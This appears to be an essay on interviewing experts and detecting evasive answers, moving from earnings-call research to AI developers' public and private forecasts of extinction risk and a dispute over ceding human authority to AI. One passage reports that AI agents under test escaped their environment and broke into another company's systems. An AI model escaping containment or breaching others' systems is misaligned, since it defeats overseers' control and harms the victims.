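The 11% figure is rough. The program wrongly flags answers as non-answers more often than it misses explicit non-answers, which pushes the figure up. But it can't detect a change of subject. When somebody asked the head of Adobe why its software cost more in Australia, he kept talking about the importance of another product, and the program would count that as an answer.

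Within the same call, managers were about 6.5 percentage points more likely to give a non-answer to a question that named a product or an organisation than to one that didn't, and about 6 points more likely to give one to a question about future financial performance than to other questions. Companies facing stiffer competition also gave more non-answers. A rise of one standard deviation in competition was associated with an increase of 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points in the rate of non-answers, depending on the measure of competition.

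Competition probably causes some of this reticence. American industries differ in many ways besides competition, so Gow and colleagues looked for a source of competition that American managers didn't control. They used the growth of Chinese imports into eight other rich countries to predict the growth of Chinese imports into the United States. Managers gave more non-answers where this method predicted more competition. The argument works only if Chinese imports into those eight countries affected American managers' answers solely through competition in the United States, which is plausible but impossible to prove.

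Companies also gave fewer non-answers overall when they were about to sell shares or bonds, but they became more reluctant to discuss future performance. Gow and colleagues attribute this reluctance to the greater risk of a lawsuit.

### Do harsh questions cause non-answers?

Analysts' questions are more likely to get a non-answer if they are negative, complicated or full of uncertainty, according to Overfelt's account of the published study. In *Let Me Get Back to You*, Barth, Mansouri and Wöbbeking (2023) used machine learning to find 1,364 three-word phrases that signal non-answers, then used them to examine about 1.2 million answers from large American companies. Wöbbeking reports in *Analysis of earnings calls* that managers were particularly evasive when questions were harsh or concerned the future. In *How do managers' non-responses during earnings calls affect analyst forecasts*,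 Liang and Carrasco Kind (2025) also found more non-answers to negative and forward-looking questions but, unlike the study Overfelt describes, fewer when analysts asked about uncertainty.

These results are correlations, so they may not contradict the experiments in which negative assumption questions drew more admissions. Analysts ask harsher questions when a company is in trouble, which is also when it has more to hide. A gentler version of the same question might have got the same refusal. Minson and colleagues assigned the wording at random, so their experiments are better evidence about wording, although nobody in them had to answer in front of competitors and lawyers.

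The harsh questions may also have been harsh in a different way. In Larcker's example, from Overfelt's article, an analyst criticises the manager by remarking that the company's research hasn't had much success, then makes a vague request for an explanation. "How many months behind schedule is the new drug?" also assumes a problem, but it contains no rebuke and calls for a number. Complexity is easier to fix. A manager asked a four-part question can answer the easiest part and ignore the rest, so the analyst should ask one part at a time.

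Share prices tend to do worse after calls with more non-answers, and option prices imply that investors expect larger swings. Wöbbeking concludes that managers who withhold answers harm their own companies. That may be true, but when a company's sales are about to fall, its managers have a reason to dodge questions, and its shares might fall just as far if they answered.

### Well-meant silence

Managers may have good reasons for not answering. A drinks company that reveals its plan for fighting off a new rival helps the rival at its own shareholders' expense. A manager with a half-finished estimate may fear that people will rely on it. Liang and Carrasco Kind point to a large body of research in which well-intentioned managers also disclose less, and they doubt that investors can tell these managers from those with something to hide.

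The study used two AI models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, to search 107,564 exchanges from 2019 to 2024 for non-answers, including irrelevant replies. After calls with more non-answers, analysts' profit forecasts were less accurate and disagreed more. The non-answers seem to have confused analysts, because if a non-answer simply signalled bad news, analysts could have lowered their forecasts and become more accurate. Direct refusals accounted for most of the pattern. This is another correlation and doesn't show that refusals make forecasts worse, since companies that are hard to understand probably both refuse more questions and are harder to forecast.

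How much a refusal reveals depends on how often the person would refuse anyway. Suppose an interviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's spokesperson has seen an alarming forecast of cancellations. She would refuse to discuss forecasts 60% of the time if she had seen one and 40% if she hadn't. After a refusal, the chance that she has seen one rises to 0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4), or about 39%. If company policy makes her refuse every time, the chance stays at 30%. The interviewer can find out whether she always refuses by asking if the company has ever published such a forecast, or by checking if she refused the same question in a good year.

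### When every direct answer is costly

People also give vague answers when they have no good alternative. In *Equivocal Communication* (1990), Janet Bavelas and her colleagues argued that this is the usual reason. If a friend asks how his bad presentation went, "badly" would hurt him and "well" would be a lie, so most people say something in between. In the researchers' experiments, people who faced such a dilemma gave vague answers, while those who could answer directly without bad consequences mostly did.

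The psychologist Peter Bull applied the idea to politicians. He and Kate Mayer had found that Margaret Thatcher and Neil Kinnock left more than half the questions unanswered in televised interviews during the 1987 British election campaign. Bull argued that many political questions have no safe reply, so interviewers cause some of the evasiveness.

A spokesperson who is asked "Will there be mass cancellations in 2028?" takes a risk with any direct answer. If she says yes, she alarms passengers and angers her boss. If she says no, a journalist may quote it back to her in 2028. If she says she doesn't know, she seems incompetent. Asking again more sternly makes all three replies riskier. It would help her more if she could give a safer reply, such as a range or a statement of what the answer depends on. But an interviewer who always accepts safer replies will never hear the awkward ones.

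### Answers to a different question

Listeners often fail to notice a change of subject. For *The Artful Dodger* (2011), Todd Rogers and Michael Norton showed people a politician in a mock debate. His answer was always about health care, but the researchers varied the question. People who heard him asked about illegal drug use trusted him about as much as those who heard him asked about health care, and many couldn't remember the question correctly. Those who heard him asked about the war on terror did notice the dodge. Viewers noticed more dodges if the question stayed on the screen during the answer.

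An interviewer can also mistake a non-answer for an answer, especially if she is already thinking about her next question. Writing the question down as a sentence with a blank, such as "The chance of at least 5% cancellations in 2028 is __%," can help her notice. If she can't fill in the blank after listening to the reply, the expert hasn't answered the question.

Researchers are trying to automate this check. SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language analysis, included a task called CLARITY in 2026. Teams built software to sort American presidents' interview answers into clear replies, ambivalent replies and clear non-replies, and into nine finer types, including deflecting, declining to answer and claiming ignorance. Language models can catch irrelevant replies that a list of phrases would miss, but they aren't consistent yet. When Liang and Carrasco Kind repeated their analysis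 100 times on a sample of exchanges, the results matched 76% of the time for GPT-4 and 69% for Llama 3.3. Even software that identified every dodge couldn't determine whether the speaker was hiding something, was protecting a trade secret or hadn't heard the question.

### AI interviewers

Stael von Holstein and Matheson considered replacing the interviewer with a computer as early as 1978. Their program could check answers for consistency, but the ranges people gave it were almost always too narrow. They recommended it only for people who had already had several interviews with a human about similar quantities. Today's AI models can prompt people for evidence, detect contradictions and suggest extreme scenarios, so this advice may be out of date. It would be worth testing whether people give them wider ranges.

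People may be more open with a machine. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues had people talk about their health with an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed a computer ran the interviewer were less afraid to disclose things and worried less about the impression they made than those who believed a person controlled it.

That study dealt with embarrassment, but a spokesperson is more likely to worry about her employer. An AI interviewer won't give her a disapproving look, but it may keep a complete transcript that her boss might obtain. The absence of a human interviewer would make her safer only if she knew who could read the transcript.

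Openness doesn't guarantee accuracy. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported on interviews that its model Claude had conducted with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI. In the general workforce group, about two thirds described AI mainly as a helper and a third described it as doing tasks for them. Anthropic's earlier analysis of how people used Claude had shown a roughly even split. The two sets of people weren't the same, so the difference may not be due to misreporting, but interviewers should compare what people say with records of what they do, where such records exist.

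### A worked exchange

In this invented conversation, a reporter is interviewing a scientist at a company that makes batteries for electric cars. They have agreed that he may quote her as "a battery scientist" without naming her company. The company has publicly promised a new battery by the end of 2030. The reporter asks what year drivers will first be able to buy a car with a battery from her company that charges from 10% to 80% in under ten minutes. She replies that the team is making excellent progress and will launch when the technology is ready.

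He asks, "Is that because nobody knows yet, or because you can't discuss the date?" instead of repeating his question. This distinguishes not knowing from declining to answer, without accusing her of either. She says it's mostly that nobody knows. If she had said she couldn't discuss the date, he could have accepted that and asked which parts of the subject she could discuss.

Since she isn't sure of the year, he asks for a range, "What is the earliest year that wouldn't astonish you, and what is the latest?" She says 2029 and 2036. He hasn't mentioned the company's target of 2030, because she might have built her range around it. Her range includes the target but extends six years beyond it.

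Now he brings up the target: "The company has said 2030. Speaking for yourself, how likely do you think that is?" This lets her give her own view without calling the company's statement false. She says perhaps one in four. He now has both the official position and her forecast on record, and can report them separately.

Finally he asks, "What could you learn in the next year that would change that number most?" She says that the test factory throws away too many of the cells it makes. She would put the chance of meeting the target at 60% if the factory can get the waste below 10% by next autumn, and at 10% if it can't.

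The reporter checks whether her numbers fit together, as with the linked questions about the drivers' strike. Her overall figure of 25% implies a 30% chance that the factory succeeds, and he asks whether that sounds right. She thinks about it, says the factory's chances are closer to even, and raises her overall figure to 35%.

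## What AI developers say publicly, privately and in surveys

In September 2026, several people at AI companies gave their own forecasts under their own names, as the fictional battery scientist did.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of racing to build AI that could improve itself. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his claim that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

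Coxon was accusing his former colleagues of shading. He named nobody and quoted no private figures, so outsiders can't check the accusation. But less than 90 minutes later, Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right. Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that works on alignment, getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

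### Who gave a number

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected statements that other researchers made over the next few days. Later that month Palisade Research, a safety non-profit, gathered video testimonials from current and former employees. Reuters described the testimonials in an article that The Jerusalem Post published as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds estimates from Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams.

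| Who | Position at the time | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction within a decade |
| Neel Nanda | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction, no period reported |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist of a non-profit, formerly at OpenAI and DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction, no period reported |
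| Marcus Williams | OpenAI | Reportedly 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Samuel Marks | Leads work at Anthropic on supervising AI | None | Extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years |
| Jason Wolfe | Technical staff, OpenAI | "I don't know" | Literal extinction |
| Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe | Alignment engineer, OpenAI | "Anybody's guess" | Curing cancer, losing every job or "maybe all dead" |
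| Anna Wang | Technical staff, Anthropic | None | Agreed with Coxon, in a personal capacity |
| Drake Thomas | Technical staff, Anthropic | None | Said that he and his colleagues were scared |
| Alex Turner | Left Google DeepMind in June | None | Agreed with Coxon |

Only four of the ten gave a number, but the others weren't necessarily being guarded. Wolfe may have been saying exactly what he believes when he wrote that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction but thought humanity would be quite lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly.

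The four numbers are also answers to different questions. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over a decade comes to about 3% over three years, far below Williams's 70%. But his figure applies only if governments and companies do nothing. If, to use invented numbers, he thinks there is an 80% chance that they will act and that this would cut the risk to 5%, his overall estimate would be 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 5% = 18%. A headline that puts his 70% next to Hubinger's 10% may therefore exaggerate their disagreement.

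Scoring estimates of the chance that AI kills everybody wouldn't make anyone more careful with them. Brier scores could be calculated only if people survived, and the lowest estimate would then score best.

### Much of the fear was already public

Many earlier public statements about AI were alarming, which suggests that AI companies had not been hiding their leaders' fears. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, had estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction, and that Elon Musk had put it as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Days before Coxon resigned, according to VandeHei and Allen, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had said that AI was entering a frightening, uncontrollable phase.

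Some company leaders have made checkable forecasts. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there would be an AI system able to build its own successor without human help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites this among its evidence that AI progress may speed up. The forecast still needs resolution criteria for "able to", but a spokesperson trying to avoid being wrong wouldn't have named a year.

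Coxon's accusation could still be true, because a forecaster can soften the description of the event instead of the number. Amodei's 25% is precise, but "really, really badly" could mean extinction, a worldwide dictatorship or a long depression. A listener who thinks of a depression will find 25% much less alarming than one who thinks of extinction. Somebody would need an executive's private and public answers to the same question, from about the same time, to show that he shades his forecasts. Coxon may have heard private answers, but he didn't publish any.

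### A statement that 1,171 people could sign

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and soon had 1,171. The signatories wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" of AI's abilities growing faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of slowing such research. They didn't mention extinction or ask anyone to slow down yet.

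Some of the same people were much blunter in the personal comments published alongside it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and compared the moment when AI starts building better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. He thought people had to coordinate to slow down if they wanted to survive.

This doesn't show that Gao understated his view when he signed the statement. A joint text has to be acceptable to the least worried person whose signature the organisers want, so it will be milder than many of the other signatories' views. The phrase "a real risk" is also as vague as the "serious possibility" that Kent's board approved, so one signatory may have taken it to mean 2% and another 60%.

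The signatories may also have disagreed about what to do. In the statement, they blamed competition for stopping any company or country from slowing down alone. Irving later told Reuters that the companies exaggerate this problem, and that anyone doing something very dangerous should just slow down.

Signing didn't take much courage either. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, so employees of their companies who added their names were agreeing with their bosses. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he wanted to help establish "common knowledge" that AI developers might need ways to coordinate, which has nothing to do with defying anyone. Each developer might already have thought so privately without knowing how many others did.

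### Why did they speak up in September?

People sometimes misrepresent what they privately want or believe because of social pressure, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. Everyone hears only the public versions, so each person may think hardly anyone shares their private view. Opinion can then seem to change suddenly once a few people speak frankly.

Suppose ten researchers at a company all privately think there is a 10% chance of extinction. The first will say so publicly whatever the others do, the second will say so once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on. Once the first speaks, all ten soon do. Now suppose the second researcher needs to hear two colleagues instead of one. The first speaks, and nobody follows. Their beliefs are the same in both cases, so the number who speak up is weak evidence of how many agree.

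The replies to Coxon look a bit like this. Hubinger answered Coxon, Wolfe answered Hubinger, and Wang wrote that Coxon's view was common among her peers at DeepMind and Anthropic. But the explanation works only if speaking up used to be risky, and Amodei had publicly given his 25% the year before. At a company whose leaders worry aloud about catastrophe, employees who think the danger is negligible may be the ones who keep quiet. Marks wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. This could be because they know more about the risks, because Anthropic tends to promote people who share its leaders' concerns, or because junior staff haven't told Marks what they think.

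Self-selection is a simpler explanation. Employees who weren't worried had little reason to answer Coxon. If only 1% of the employees at a company of 5,000 seriously feared extinction, that would still be 50 people, more than enough to fill Zeteo's list. Palisade presumably went looking for worried people to film. Wang and Marks also described their colleagues' views, but people tend to talk most with those who think like them.

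Still, the speakers weren't a tiny fringe. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something about as bad. Their answers weren't prompted by anyone's resignation. But most AI researchers probably don't regard extinction as their main worry, since few named it when O'Donovan and colleagues asked.

VandeHei and Allen report a more cynical explanation from critics, that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their own value and to attract regulation that would favour established companies. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect magazine, that the industry itself has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. Hubinger posted his estimate weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public at a valuation of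 up to $2 trillion.

The idea that such warnings are advertising doesn't fit Coxon very well, because he gave up his shares in Anthropic in order to leave, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Thomas wrote that he would give up his own shares for a 1% better chance of survival. He may mean it, but he gave up no money by saying so, because nobody can offer him that trade. Anthropic also planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list remote dangers in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what anyone there believes, even if it seems an odd way to sell shares.

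A belief can also be both sincere and profitable. Even if Anthropic gained from Hubinger's post, he could have meant every word.

The last common explanation is that people in AI quote probabilities loosely. Axios describes a "probabilistic dialect" in which 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Hubinger, Nanda and Hinton all gave 10% as either an estimate or a lower limit, which is suspicious because people who haven't worked out a probability often choose a round number. They might have given a very different number if asked for odds, as the public did in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment. But Nanda called his own 10% "ridiculously high", so he at least seems to mean it as a real probability.

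*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes an event in October 2026 where its author, an academic, found other academics reluctant to speculate about the distant future. Academics learned to prefer solid results to predictions during the "AI winters", after earlier researchers' failure to deliver what they had promised gave the field a bad name. An academic and a company researcher could therefore hold the same belief and sound different. The paper also mentions researchers who say that AI will surely soon surpass people at every mental task but otherwise seem to live as before. They may hold their forecast loosely, or they may believe it but not know what to do about it.

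All four explanations assume that private beliefs stayed roughly the same, but people may have changed their minds. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating what AI can do, wrote in his comment on the July statement that the recent pace of progress had been a shock. If such people became more worried over the summer, they may have been candid both before and after.

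### Evidence that would separate the explanations

An outside organisation could ask all the employees of several companies for their probability of extinction by a fixed date, collect the answers anonymously, and repeat the survey every few months. The explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | What the surveys should find | Other useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking became safer | Private estimates were high before September and hardly rose | Old messages in which the speakers gave the same figures privately |
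| Only the alarmed spoke | Most employees give much lower estimates than the speakers | Interviews with randomly chosen employees |
| Marketing | The speakers give lower estimates anonymously than in public | Instructions from managers about what to post |
| Loose probabilities | Estimates change greatly with the dates or the scale of the answer | Speakers can't explain how they reached their figures |
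| Beliefs changed | Estimates rose after particular events | The same people also revised their forecasts of AI progress |

Several of these explanations could be true together. Ten worried people might speak because it had become safer, give loose numbers, and work for a company that profits from the attention. The survey would also need a high response rate. It is too late to ask people in August 2026 what they thought then, and dated messages or forecasts that employees recorded at the time would be much better evidence than their memories of old estimates.

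### Surveys of researchers and staff

In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced models. This sounds far stronger than the July statement, but the percentage means little without the sample, the response rate and the exact question. "Slowing or stopping" covers both a researcher who wants a few extra months of testing and one who wants a permanent ban. Many more people would probably agree to slow down if they were asked to assume that China would do the same.

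The survey also measured what researchers want, which isn't a substitute for asking what they expect. A researcher who thinks the chance of extinction is 1% may want a slowdown because she considers 1% far too high, while another who thinks it is 20% may oppose one because she expects less careful companies to take the lead.

Staff at AI companies can answer more specific questions because they use new models before anyone else. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a public document describing tests of the model, Anthropic reported that its researchers thought the model made them about four times as productive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites this figure but describes it as a likely overestimate.

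"Four times as productive" can mean several things. Suppose a researcher spends half her week writing code, and the model lets her write it four times as fast. A week's work now takes 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 of a week, so she gets through 1.6 times as much overall. She could honestly answer "four times" if she was thinking of code, or "1.6 times" if she was thinking of her whole job. Asking what she finished last month, and how long it would have taken without the model, would make her answer easier to interpret.

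An employee of an AI developer might say that a model could replace a junior researcher because it writes better code than a new graduate, but say no when asked whether she would leave it alone with a project for a month. Her first answer wasn't necessarily guarded or dishonest, since she may have had a smaller job in mind, such as writing code.

Comparing staff opinions with test results also helps. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites work by Favaro and Clark, who compared the research decisions of Claude models with those of human researchers. Models from 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. The test doesn't rely on researchers' estimates of their own productivity, though it also doesn't show how much faster they work.

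### The dispute between Axios and Anthropic

Journalists can report what employees say privately, but readers may find these reports hard to interpret. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) wrote on 25 November that a consensus had developed among some Anthropic employees that humanity would hand authority over to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people), and in many cases should. She attributed this to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions.

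Mills also quoted earlier public remarks by Amodei. In February he told the *New York Times* that people would want AI to take over decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

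Amodei replied the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as saying he didn't believe people should "surrender human free will" and that it was "absurd" to suggest he did. He distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its article. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that he hadn't addressed his earlier remarks.

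Amodei and the unnamed sources could all have been telling the truth. Amodei was describing his own view, while Mills's main claim was about some of Amodei's employees. Neither Amodei's denial nor the spokesperson's answer about how the company trains Claude shows what those employees think. "A consensus among some employees" could describe 12 people or 1,200, because it covers only the employees who agree. Even Amodei's remark about life-critical cases is compatible with his reply if he meant tasks like driving, although "life-critical" could cover much more.

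"Surrender human free will" is also a phrase almost anybody would reject. Asking an executive whether he supported it was blunt but not specific, like asking Lovingood whether managers and engineers saw the shuttle's engines differently, and both questions got a flat denial. "Should a hospital let an AI system overrule its doctors if the system makes fewer fatal mistakes?" would be harder to dismiss, and people who all reject the slogan might answer it differently.

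Everyone in the dispute had something to gain. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public the week before. Several of the critics ran or worked for its competitors, and Amodei accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Dean Ball, the most useful witness who spoke on the record, also worked for a competitor, as OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He told Mills that the view was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, and that they don't always think it is good.

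Ball had given a lecture on this at Harvard the month before, and OpenAI published a version as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him explaining that people agree because they share the intuition that it is "inevitable", not because they think it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports a similar private remark from an unnamed employee of a large AI company, who says that rule by a superintelligent AI isn't his preferred outcome, but that he can't see any other.

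That employee gave a forecast, but a hurried journalist could report it as a wish. Experts who know this have a good reason to be guarded, even if they trust the interviewer to keep them anonymous. The interviewer can reduce the risk by asking two questions and publishing both answers. For example, she could ask, "What is the probability that by 2040 at least one national government will let an AI system set its budget, with no person able to overrule it?" and then, "Would you want that to happen?" Nobody can fairly accuse an expert who answers "60%" and "no" of wanting the forecast to come true, even though it is frank and alarming.
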